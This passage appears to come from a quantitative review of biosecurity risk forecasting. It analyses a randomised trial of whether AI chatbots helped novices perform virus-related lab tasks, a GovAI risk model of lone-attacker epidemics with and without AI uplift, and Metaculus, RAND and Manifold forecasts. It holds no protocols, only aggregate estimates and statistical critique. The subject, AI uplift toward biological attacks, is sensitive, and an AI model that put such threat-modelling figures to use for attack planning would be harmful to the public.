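The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The researchers' planning figures were also too high, and for the internet group they were further from the actual results than the median forecast. The researchers had expected 53% of the internet group to grow cells successfully, which was nearly right, but 58.5% to assemble the DNA, more than three times the actual share.

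Chance can explain some of these errors but not all. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, a group of 76 would still have had five or fewer successes about one time in ten. The errors for the AI group are much harder to attribute to chance. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, which implies about twelve successes among 77 people, the group would have had four or fewer less than once in 200 trials.

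It is less clear that forecasters overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances of success. The median forecasts of all 77 were 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of about 2.25. That ratio is inside the trial's confidence interval and just inside the Bayesian model's range for the core tasks, 0.69 to 2.35. The trial does rule out the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, because by a standard calculation the data are compatible with anything from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Much of the forecasters' error therefore came from greatly overestimating how capable novices were in a laboratory.

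The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but their medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.33, close to the Bayesian estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. This could be a coincidence, because the ratio of two medians may not match any one virologist's opinion. The virologists may also have assumed that someone who can follow a protocol can do the lab work, because it had long been routine for them, and this would lead them to expect many novices to succeed with or without a chatbot.

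### How firm the ranking is

To find the most accurate forecasters, Parry and colleagues used s-scores on twelve questions whose answers were known. S-scores belong to a family of rules for scoring forecasts that give a range of values instead of a single probability. The standard rule multiplies the distance between each forecast value and the outcome by a weight. A 75th percentile is supposed to be above the outcome three times in four, so the weight is 0.25 if it is too high and 0.75 if it is too low. The weights are reversed for a 25th percentile, and both are 0.5 for a median.

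Suppose that one forecaster's 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile for the AI group were 10%, 16% and 30%, and another's were 4%, 8% and 12%. The outcome was 5.2%, so their penalties are:

- 0.75 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 10.8 + 0.25 × 24.8 = 15.2
- 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.25 × 6.8 = 3.4

The second forecaster does better by being closer to the outcome, and also by giving a narrower range that still includes it.

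The top fifth of forecasters by s-score consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top fifteen would include no virologists about 1.5% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence that the virologists did worse, because it was calculated after seeing the result, and Parry and colleagues call the choice of the top fifth arbitrary.

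Parry and colleagues' direct comparisons of the groups give weaker evidence, with none of the four p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Virologists gave higher forecasts than everyone else for both the AI group (p = 0.065) and the internet group (p = 0.179). Comparing superforecasters with both kinds of expert together gave p-values of 0.239 for the AI group and 0.727 for the internet group. The value of 0.727 is surprisingly high for medians of 8.2% and 20%, probably because the test compares averages, and a few high answers in a group of 30 move an average much more than a median.

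Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from the actual forecasters to see how often a pattern held. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, an order Parry and colleagues call robust. That share is far above the one in six expected by chance, but the order may have been absent from nearly a quarter of the samples.

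A bootstrap can't correct for having only one trial. All twelve questions were about the same novices in the same laboratory, and most people's forecasts of the main result were too high. That favours the group with the lowest forecasts, whether its members understood the problem or were just sceptical by habit. If 35% of the AI group had succeeded, the virologists would have looked like the best judges. Parry and colleagues say that a single noisy result can't settle whether forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge.

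### Outbreak forecasts before and after

FRI also wanted to know whether the trial would change people's minds about the danger. Before the result, the 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Unlike the question Williams and colleagues asked, theirs counted $1 trillion in damages as an alternative to 100,000 deaths, so an outbreak that killed far fewer people could qualify if governments shut down much of the economy to stop it.

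Forecasters who predicted the trial's results more accurately gave only slightly lower forecasts of an outbreak. The 15 most accurate had a median forecast of 0.18%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Forecasters can agree on what a novice with a chatbot will manage in eight weeks and still differ seventyfold on the risk of an epidemic, because the risk also depends on accidents, governments, and how many people want to cause an epidemic.

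Three months later FRI told the forecasters the result, and 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their forecast, eight did not change it and one raised it, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The direction of the change is probably not due to chance. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been as likely to go up as down, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would happen less than 1% of the time. But the trial may not be the only cause, because participants also saw each other's forecasts before answering again, and three months of other news had passed. FRI had no comparison group that saw the forecasts but not the trial result, so nobody can tell how much each influence contributed.

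The same problem affects another finding, that the forecasters' range of opinion on outbreak risk became much narrower. In the XPT, months of argument left the two sides about as far apart as before. The difference may be that people in the XPT had nothing new to learn about extinction, whereas nearly everyone here had just discovered that they were wrong about something specific. That may be a better explanation than that data persuade people when arguments don't, because XPT participants had also seen one another's numbers. The narrower range doesn't show that the new forecasts are accurate.

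Thirty people didn't change their forecasts at all, and for many of them this was reasonable. Someone who thought that most of the risk came from laboratory accidents or state programmes had little reason to care how undergraduates performed. The same was true of a forecaster who had expected AI to give novices little help in 2025 and was mainly worried about the models of 2028. Parry and colleagues found that people cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus from start to finish by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak, as one would expect if they saw many obstacles between making a virus and causing an outbreak.

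### Imagined results

FRI also asked participants to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to forecast the outbreak risk in 2028 for several possible results:

| Imagined share of the AI group that completes the core tasks | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the 25% case, participants assumed that only 5% of the internet group succeeded, so AI made success five times as likely. The forecast risk of an outbreak roughly doubled.

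These medians lie almost on a straight line. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 points to the risk, and extending the line back to zero success leaves a risk of about 0.2%. This suggests that a typical forecaster thinks two-thirds of the risk at today's success rates has nothing to do with novices and chatbots, which would explain why a fivefold gain in skill only doubles it. This is a rough reading of three medians, and FRI didn't ask participants to divide the risk this way.

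The earlier caution about harm and signals applies here, since success by half the novices would also be evidence of very fast progress in AI generally. But most participants thought that success in the trial would be closely tied to the ability to make an influenza virus, which makes the trial a better signal than a written test. Their 1.3% forecast is very close to the 1.25% that experts in the 2025 study gave when they assumed that half of non-experts could make such a virus.

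The answers are slightly inconsistent. After seeing the 2025 result, the median participant expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026, so assuming a result of 5% should barely change outbreak forecasts. But the median forecast was 0.3% with that assumption, compared with a post-trial median of 0.2% without it. If both figures come from the second survey, the fall in the median forecast after the trial is no larger than the difference between two ways of asking almost the same question.

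### Forecasts of a repeat

Participants expected AI to help novices more over time, but only slowly. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% (interquartile range 6% to 7.5%) for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% (8% to 15%) for one in 2030. In a group of 77, the 2026 range corresponds to about five or six people succeeding.

Such close agreement suggests that most forecasters started from the 2025 result and adjusted it slightly upwards. That result was an imprecise starting point, because four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to about 13%. Even a repeat with the same models could easily give 3% or 10%. If the forecasters are right about 2030, a trial of the same size would probably find only four or five more successes than in 2025, so it would be hard to show that anything had changed.

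Whether 7% is too low depends largely on why the novices failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and by watching others. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. During the trial, the AI group also became less convinced that the models helped, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not help much.

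A second explanation is that the advice was bad. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, reports a SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices at a planning stage that could be completed entirely on a computer, but their laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that the hands-on part was less of a barrier than it had seemed. However, the 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with a good plan.

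According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They think a new trial could find more uplift. But good advice at this one stage would not have produced the 25% success rate that FRI asked forecasters to imagine. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so the rate would have been 18% even if all of them had also completed the other two core tasks. To reach 25%, AI would have to help with more than one task.

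Other trials give mixed guidance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI helped novices substantially on computer-based tasks lasting up to 13 hours, and that novices with AI beat experts on several tests, but the trial involved no laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested novices in a laboratory, using Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of such work. But Hong and colleagues class it among pilot studies with no more than ten participants, which is far too few to estimate an effect precisely.

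Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, argues in an article for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, that researchers should run such trials about every six months because AI companies release models faster than anyone can test them this way. Four new frontier models appeared while this trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he reports for one leading set of written biology tests, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. He also warns that trials may understate what AI makes possible outside them, because people take time to learn how to use new models and others build better tools on top of them.

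Active Site has promised to repeat the study. A project description on MATS's *Active Site* page refers to "our 2026 study" and to combining its data with data from earlier trials, so a second trial seems to have taken place or to be under way. No results appear to be public yet. If the new trial uses the same tasks, it will be the first test of the 7% forecast.

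## Risk models filled in by experts and forecasters

A trial like Active Site's measures only one of the steps between wanting to cause an epidemic and causing one. A risk model is meant to cover all of them. The analyst splits the event into factors, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates. Engineers developed the method for technical systems, and people have since applied it to aircraft bombs, nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

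Righetti's report, written at the non-profit GovAI, applies the method to AI and biological attacks. He asked what an AI test result implies about risk, for example how much more likely an epidemic is if a trial finds that AI lets 10% more science graduates make a virus.

He defined the event narrowly. The attacker must be one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The epidemic must come from a pathogen that spreads between people, and it must cause more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. That death threshold is a tenth of the one in FRI's surveys, but the definition leaves out accidents, states and larger groups, so he regards his result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI.

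### The six parameters

| Parameter | What it estimates | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with a given level of education and enough money | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Low |
| Operational success | Share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, including the police | Medium |
| Radicalization | Share who would spend at least a month on such an attack in a given year | Low |
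| Escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | Low |
| Deaths | Deaths if it does | High |

He estimated the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

The first and last parameters are based on good data. Righetti estimated the number of actors by extrapolating US figures on degrees and household wealth to the whole world. He estimated deaths from studies of natural epidemics since 1600, arriving at 2.5 million, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

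The people he interviewed disagreed strongly about how likely laboratory success was. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. In an earlier study, 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%. The answers in FRI's 2025 survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for the biologists. As a crude check, he looked at error rates in other skilled work, such as surgery. He settled on 1% for the STEM graduates and 20% for the biologists.

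These rates also depend on how long people keep trying. From past terrorist plots and the same survey, Righetti estimated that of those who tried for a month, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. He also compared these estimates with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

To estimate the chance of operational success, he looked at attempts at other difficult crimes. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 45% succeeded, but individuals seeking biological weapons succeeded in only 10 of 48 attempts. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists. All these records have gaps, especially for failures nobody noticed.

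The rate of radicalization was the hardest to estimate. Righetti judged that the public record contains about two STEM graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He converted this to 0.01 per million people a year. If people attempt epidemic terrorism about as often as Americans plot to kill their president, the rate is nearer 0.1. He used 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.3 for the biologists. He treated the FRI survey as an upper bound because some answers were so high that he suspected people had misread the question.

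He estimated the chance of escalation by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance that a known pathogen design could cause an epidemic at 40%, the chance that the attacker identifies it at 50%, and the chance that it then takes off at 80%. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. The FRI panel had split into two camps over the first probability, so he gave its answers little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts, which readers can't check.

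### The baseline, by hand

One row of Righetti's summary table is mislabelled. It gives the share of each group that "would still be caught or stopped" as 67%, 33% and 33%, which would make biologists with doctorates the most likely to fail. In the body of his report, Righetti defines the same parameter as the share who succeed, gives it as 65%, 26% and 26%, and explains that the biologists should find the obstacles easier. The row must show success rates, which also fit his total of 89,000 people able to carry out both stages. Treating the figures as failure rates would give about 300,000.

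With the body's figures, the baseline is:

| | Biology doctorates | STEM bachelor's degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Able to do both | 19,500 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

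The attacks add up to about 0.008 a year, or one every 125 years. Multiplying by the 20% chance of escalation gives

0.0079 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16% a year.

Righetti reports a median of 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, from 100,000 simulation runs. Each run drew a value for each parameter from a range he had specified and multiplied the values.

The hand product comes close partly because two errors happen to offset each other. Some of his central values lie above the middle of their ranges, which makes the product too high. The biologists' 20%, for instance, has a range of 5% to 50%, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 16%. Adding up the three groups' typical values makes the result too low, because each group has a small chance of being far more dangerous than its median, and the total is high if any one of them is. His simulated median attack rates for the three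 groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which add up to 0.5%, while his median for all three together is about 0.75% (he rounds it to 1%).

The same skew affects the figure of 2,000 "expected deaths" a year. It is the median of the simulated results, but "expected deaths" normally means the average. Multiplying 0.16% by 2.5 million already gives 4,000. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), his range of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies an average of about 8,000.

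### When AI helps in the laboratory and with planning

Righetti's first AI scenario has two conditions. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.5 for teams using only the internet in a 2023 study. He assumed that nobody adds new safeguards. The inputs change as follows:

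| | Biology doctorates | STEM bachelor's degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to do both | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (no change) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

The total is 0.056 attacks a year, and a fifth of that is 1.1%. The simulated median is 1.05% (he rounds it to 1.0% in his abstract), with a range of 0.15% to about 13%. His median for deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of a life.

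Taking the mislabelled row literally would give about 2.4% here. The mistake barely changes the baseline, because it lowers the biologists' contribution and raises everyone else's by similar amounts. It has a larger effect with AI, because most of the risk then comes from the larger groups.

Righetti kept the rates of operational success at 65%, 26% and 26% even when AI helps with planning. He had set those rates for people capable enough to make a virus without AI. Once AI helps many more people through the laboratory stage, the typical person who gets through is less capable, and he assumed that this cancels out the benefit of better plans.

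Two other choices matter more. In one, he doubled the share of people outside the biology group who would try, reasoning that better odds would tempt more of them. Without the doubling, the product calculated by hand is about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the rise comes from a guess about motivation.

He also added the trial's ten-point gain directly to the graduates' overall success rate. That rate is meant to include people who give up early, and he estimated that only about a third of those who try would last the trial's three months. A ten-point gain among those who stay is therefore closer to three points among everyone who starts. Using three points instead of ten also lowers the result to about 0.7%, and making both changes lowers it to about 0.5%, three times the baseline. But people who keep going for a year might gain more than ten points from AI, which would raise the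 figure again.

The laboratory condition was hard for the AI of mid-2025 to meet. Active Site's trial data were compatible with a gain of at most about seven points, on tasks somewhat easier than making influenza. Righetti modelled a second scenario in which AI also helps to discover new dangerous viruses. This raised the annual risk only to 1.3%, but it raised the median deaths to about 52,000 because he assumed that each epidemic would be much deadlier.

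### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti picked experts whose published work showed differing views. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether the biological threat is exaggerated. FRI recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its own survey.

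He advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task. They read a draft of his reasoning and gave low and high estimates for each parameter, and an online calculator showed them what their estimates implied. They could give a different final answer if they didn't believe the calculator's result. Afterwards they saw one another's results and could revise their own.

| Annual chance of a lone-attacker epidemic | Baseline (90% range) | AI helps with laboratory and planning (90% range) |
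|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

Each range given for the reviewers runs from the median of their lower limits to the median of their upper limits, so it leaves out the extremes of opinion. For some parameters, one reviewer's whole 90% range lay above another's.

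The agreement on the final figures is weaker support than it seems, because everyone had read Righetti's estimates first and may have anchored on them. FRI's 2025 survey is a more independent check on the baseline, since its participants hadn't seen his numbers and he didn't know their median of 0.3%. But the survey covered a different event and supplied some of his inputs.

The reviewers had the most trouble with operational success. At least five questioned whether estimating it was useful at all, and one found it too intertwined with laboratory success to separate the two. Both groups also gave "everyone else" a lower rate than Righetti did.

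They also disagreed about motive. The superforecasters' range for STEM graduates was about three times as high as his. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalized, and two thought the opposite. Three decided against raising the rate in the AI scenario, one of them because an increase seemed too speculative. That may help explain why their 0.6% is so close to the 0.7% that his own inputs give without the increase. The experts also expected AI to increase the number of capable people much less than he did, from 75,000 to 350,000 rather than from 89,000 to 981,000.

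Righetti's summary on GovAI's web page for the report gives different numbers from the PDF. It presents as his own conclusion that the annual probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. The probabilities match the reviewers' medians in the PDF, but they may come from an earlier draft. The PDF's figures are the ones to use because it shows how he reached them.

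### Whether splitting the event up helps

The main benefit of these models is that people can see what they disagree about. When someone says only that the risk is 0.3%, nobody can tell whether they think viruses are hard to make or that few people want to make them. With Righetti's model, a sceptic can replace one number and see how much the answer changes. In his tests, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness to one in a million. Raising both took it above 100,000.

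A model also shows where better evidence would help. More trials like Active Site's would narrow the estimate of laboratory success, and tests of existing defences would do the same for operational success.

The usual objection to these models is that errors multiply. If five inputs are each twice as high as they should be, the product is 32 times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, making a typical error nearer a factor of five. But one person's errors are often not independent, because someone who overrates terrorists' skill probably does so at every stage. Righetti points out that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions using similar models of nuclear terrorism.

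Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also make the estimate too low. Each stage needs a probability that assumes success at the earlier stages, and people tend to forget this. Suppose that ten graduates in a thousand could make the virus and that seven of those ten, being unusually able and determined, would also get past the practical obstacles. The right answer is 0.7%. If only a fifth of graduates in general could get past the obstacles, a careless analyst would multiply 1% by 20% and get 0.2%. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and asked for a separate overall judgement partly to guard against it. Not everyone found the procedure easier than a direct guess, and one reviewer wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

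Terrorism is harder to model this way than machinery because attackers adapt to defences. An attacker who finds one route blocked may choose another or give up, so a new defence can change several parameters at once. Righetti reports long arguments over whether the method suits terrorism at all. Writers who accept it recommend keeping the models simple, consulting experts with a range of views, and presenting the qualitative case alongside the numbers.

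The estimates of intent are the weakest part of the model. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in the hand calculation, and their estimated radicalization rate ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million. That range contributes about two-thirds of the uncertainty, measured on a logarithmic scale, in how often they would attack. For STEM graduates, the historical estimate rests on about two cases. Even if both are good comparisons, two events in 30 years are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 events over the same period. An appendix to the same report puts the chance that a given person would seriously try at one in a billion a year, about thirty times lower than the main model's rate for STEM graduates.

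At the main rate of 0.03 per million a year, 20 million graduates would make 0.6 serious attempts a year, or 18 in 30 years, if those who would fail are as willing to try as those who would succeed. That is nine times the number of past cases Righetti found. The public record could be that incomplete, since many plots collapse before anyone hears of them. It shows about eight incidents involving ricin, a plant poison, in the United States this century, but some specialists told him the true number was above ten a year. Government agencies may hold better data on abandoned and foiled plots, and he thinks they are more likely than outside researchers to narrow this estimate.

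## Prediction platforms and standing forecasting panels

Besides the surveys, Righetti cites bioterrorism forecasts from Good Judgment and from Metaculus, a website where anyone can answer forecasting questions. A survey records opinion at one moment, but these organisations can keep a question open for months or years, so forecasters can change their answers in response to events.

### How platforms combine forecasts

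On Metaculus, users enter a probability and can revise it at any time. The site publishes a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and has also calculated a version that gives more weight to users with good track records. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, the community's answers to one set of questions implied a 12.16% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by 2100, compared with 3.66% for the version weighted by track record.

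Good Judgment uses far fewer people and selects them for accuracy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the company recruited its professional superforecasters from the most accurate 1–2% in the IARPA tournament and has since added the top few forecasters from its public site. They discuss each question online, and the company publishes one combined forecast.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 5 cents implies a probability of about 5%. Polymarket's traders use real money, and Manifold's mostly use play money. In April 2025, Manifold also invited users on its page for *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* to join sweepstakes markets and withdraw their winnings as cash. Larger bets move the price more, whether the bettor knows more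 or just has more money.

### Incentives on rare and distant events

Most people on Metaculus forecast for points. On a yes/no question, the site's baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Answering 50% earns 0, and being certain and right earns 100. Suppose the true chance of an epidemic is 0.3% and a forecaster is about to enter 1%. Research that brought the forecast down to 0.3% would raise the expected score by about half a point. Finding out that an apparently even election is really an 80% chance for one side would raise it by 28 points. Someone who wants points should spend the time on the election.

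Metaculus developed its *Biosecurity Tournament* (2022) with IFP and the non-profit Guarding Against Pandemics. Forecasters competed for $25,000 across 36 questions, or about $700 a question. The tournament focused on global catastrophic biological risks and ran until January 2025, but a question that opened on its first day, about a pathogen killing more than 25 million people, isn't due to resolve until 2033.

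Real-money prediction markets can overstate the probability of unlikely, distant events because traders have to tie up their money until the contract resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an engineered pandemic begins within five years, and a trader is certain that none will. The trader can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no pandemic. But at 4% interest, 82 cents in a savings account also grows to $1 in five years. The bet is worth making only if the "no" contract costs less than 82 cents, which means the "yes" price is above 18 cents. The market could therefore show an 18% chance of a pandemic that every trader considers impossible. Some exchanges reduce this distortion by paying interest on open positions.

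Extinction markets are distorted in the opposite direction. Nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out, so even a trader who thinks it likely has no reason to buy, and the price should fall towards zero. Forecasting for points has the same problem. According to the forum post, a commenter complained that nobody has an incentive to do well on Metaculus's long-run questions and that the feedback is terrible. Some forecasters have joked about giving low probabilities on the extinction questions.

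A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave most winning traders alive, but the exchange might have closed and money might buy much less, so traders would want a discount for those risks too. The bias in a market on biological disasters therefore depends on the severity and the deadline, and correcting for both would be hard.

### The 2016 bioterrorism questions

Metaculus opened a series of questions about pandemics and biological attacks in June 2016. In *Pandemic series*, the user Anthony asked whether there would be "a significant bioterror attack by 2025". Righetti cites this question, on which 132 forecasters gave a median probability of 50%. Anthony also asked about a "devastating" attack, and forecasters gave it a 15% chance.

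| Question in the series | Forecasters | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using a genetically engineered virus by 2020 | 81 | 32% | No |
| Reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the US by 2020 | 101 | 15% | No |
| Bioterror attack against crops or livestock by 2020 | 155 | 5% | No |
| Significant bioterror attack by 2025 | 132 | 50% | Awaiting resolution in October 2024 |
| Devastating bioterror attack by 2025 | 131 | 15% | Awaiting resolution in October 2024 |
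| Major naturally originated pandemic by 2026 | 238 | 10% | Closed, awaiting resolution |

The deadline for the 50% forecast is uncertain. The title in Righetti's link ends in 2020, so Metaculus seems to have changed it. If forecasters were thinking of 2025, 50% works out to about 8% a year, almost the same as the mean in the 2015 bioweapons Delphi study. If they were thinking of 2020, it is about 18% a year. No large biological attack is publicly known from either period.

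The three resolved questions all came out "no", which doesn't say much against the forecasters. If the events were independent, the medians imply a 55% chance that none would happen:

0.68 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.55.

The 32% for an engineered virus still looks high, since it amounts to about 10% a year for something that nobody is known to have done. The crowd's baseline score on that question was 42.3, according to Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016), while a forecast of 2% would have scored about 97. The crowd's peer score, which compares its forecast with those of individual participants, was 18.4, meaning that the median gave the right answer about 20% more probability than a typical participant did. Combining the forecasts therefore helped, but the typical forecast was poor.

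Forecasters were less worried about theft and agriculture. They gave a probability of 15% on Metaculus' *Reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in US by 2020?* (2016) and 5% on the crops and livestock question in Metaculus' *Pandemic series*, where a few high answers raised the mean to 9.3%.

Anthony's question about a major natural pandemic drew 238 forecasts, the most of any question in the table, with a median of 10%. The crowd thought a significant bioterror attack was about five times as likely over a similar period. COVID-19 began three and a half years after the series opened. If it counts as a major natural pandemic, which depends on the definition of "major" and on where the virus came from, the crowd ranked the two risks in the wrong order.

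### The Ragnarök series

Metaculus's forecast of a biological collapse is the product of its forecasts on several questions. The Ragnarök series, which began in 2018, covers a global catastrophe before 2100, defined as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years. Further questions are conditional on such a catastrophe.

- Metaculus' *If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to biotechnology* (2018) has a median of 23% (interquartile range 15% to 35%) from 222 forecasters.
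- Metaculus' *If a global biological catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the human population* is about how severe such a disaster would be. In September 2026 its 166 forecasters gave a median of 7% to a fall of at least 95%.

Multiplying the two gives 1.6%, the share of global catastrophes that would be biological and kill nearly everyone. If the chance of any global catastrophe by 2100 were 10%, the chance of one that is biological and kills nearly everyone would be 0.16%. Williams lists Metaculus's 2021 figure as 0.17%, between the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens and the biorisk experts' 1%. By September 2023, a similar calculation gave 0.07%.

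These comparisons slightly favor the superforecasters' critics, because the Metaculus figure should be well above any forecast of extinction. A 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive, while the XPT's definition of extinction required fewer than 5,000 survivors.

No single forecaster produced the 0.17% figure. Different people answered each question, and someone who thought biotechnology the most likely cause may never have looked at the question about severity. The conditional questions resolve only if the catastrophe happens, so most people who forecast on them can expect never to receive a score. The forum post also criticizes the long-run forecasts as inconsistent. Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100, about a fortieth of the 12.16% that the series implied for a 95% fall in population. Both figures could be right if nearly every such collapse left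 survivors who recovered, but probably few forecasters had considered this.

### Open questions on engineered pandemics

Several questions about human-caused outbreaks are still unresolved.

| Event | Latest forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030 (Metaculus) | 25% (160 forecasters) | October 2025 |
| An engineered pandemic infects a billion people within five years of artificial general intelligence (Metaculus) | 3% (54 forecasters) | October 2025 |
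| A novel pathogen, natural or not, kills over 25 million people between 2022 and 2031 (Metaculus) | 5% (299 forecasters) | Closed January 2025 |
| Bioengineering causes a pandemic or a major animal or plant epidemic before 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 7% | December 2025 |
| An AI system designs a pathogen that causes an emergency by 2030 (Manifold) | 21% | May 2026 |

The 25% comes from Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), and it may be out of date. A person who gave 25% when the question opened in February 2019 implied a risk of about 2.6% a year. At that annual risk, the forecast should have fallen to about 10% by October 2025, because most of the time had passed without an attack. Better AI could justify keeping the forecast at 25%, but many of the 160 forecasters may have entered a number years ago and never updated it.

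Metaculus' *Will there be a novel pathogen that kills over 25 million people* (2022) drew more forecasters than its question on when a biological attack against crops or livestock will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Forecasts on the pathogen question had an interquartile range of 3% to 11%. The crops and livestock question had only 13 forecasters when its median date was 2052. By October 2025 it had 15, and the median was 2045.

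RAND runs its own crowd-forecasting site. Its question *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) covers accidents as well as attacks, but the organism must be engineered, so an unaltered virus that escaped from a laboratory wouldn't count. Two recognised sources must declare that people caused the event, or whoever engineered the organism must credibly admit it. If an outbreak's origin remained as disputed as COVID-19's, the question could resolve "no" even if a laboratory had been responsible.

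RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the 7% consensus, or about 1.8% a year. The experts in FRI's 2025 study put the annual risk at 0.3%, but that figure is for an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, while RAND's question includes animal and plant diseases.

A participant on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site explained how the question might resolve "yes". The participant found no base rate, considered a deliberate attack with a pandemic virus the least likely route because the attacker couldn't control the virus, and expected most of the danger to come from laboratory accidents. But the participant also thought the crowd might be overlooking plants. The rules mention the announcement of "a new plant disease outbreak", which could cover something far less serious than a pandemic. The 7% may therefore combine forecasts based on quite different readings of the question.

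Manifold's 21% is less credible. Any pathogen designed by AI is engineered, so one would expect this probability to be lower than RAND's, although Manifold's *Will an AI system design a pathogen* also counts smaller outbreaks that the World Health Organization calls emergencies. Traders had staked very little play money. In the comments, one trader multiplied a 20% chance that AI designs a pathogen unaided, a 10% chance that it escapes and a 50% chance that it then spreads far enough, which gives 1%. Including designs with substantial human input raised the estimate to about 5%. Both estimates are far below the market price, and the earlier calculation about interest may explain why traders haven't corrected it.

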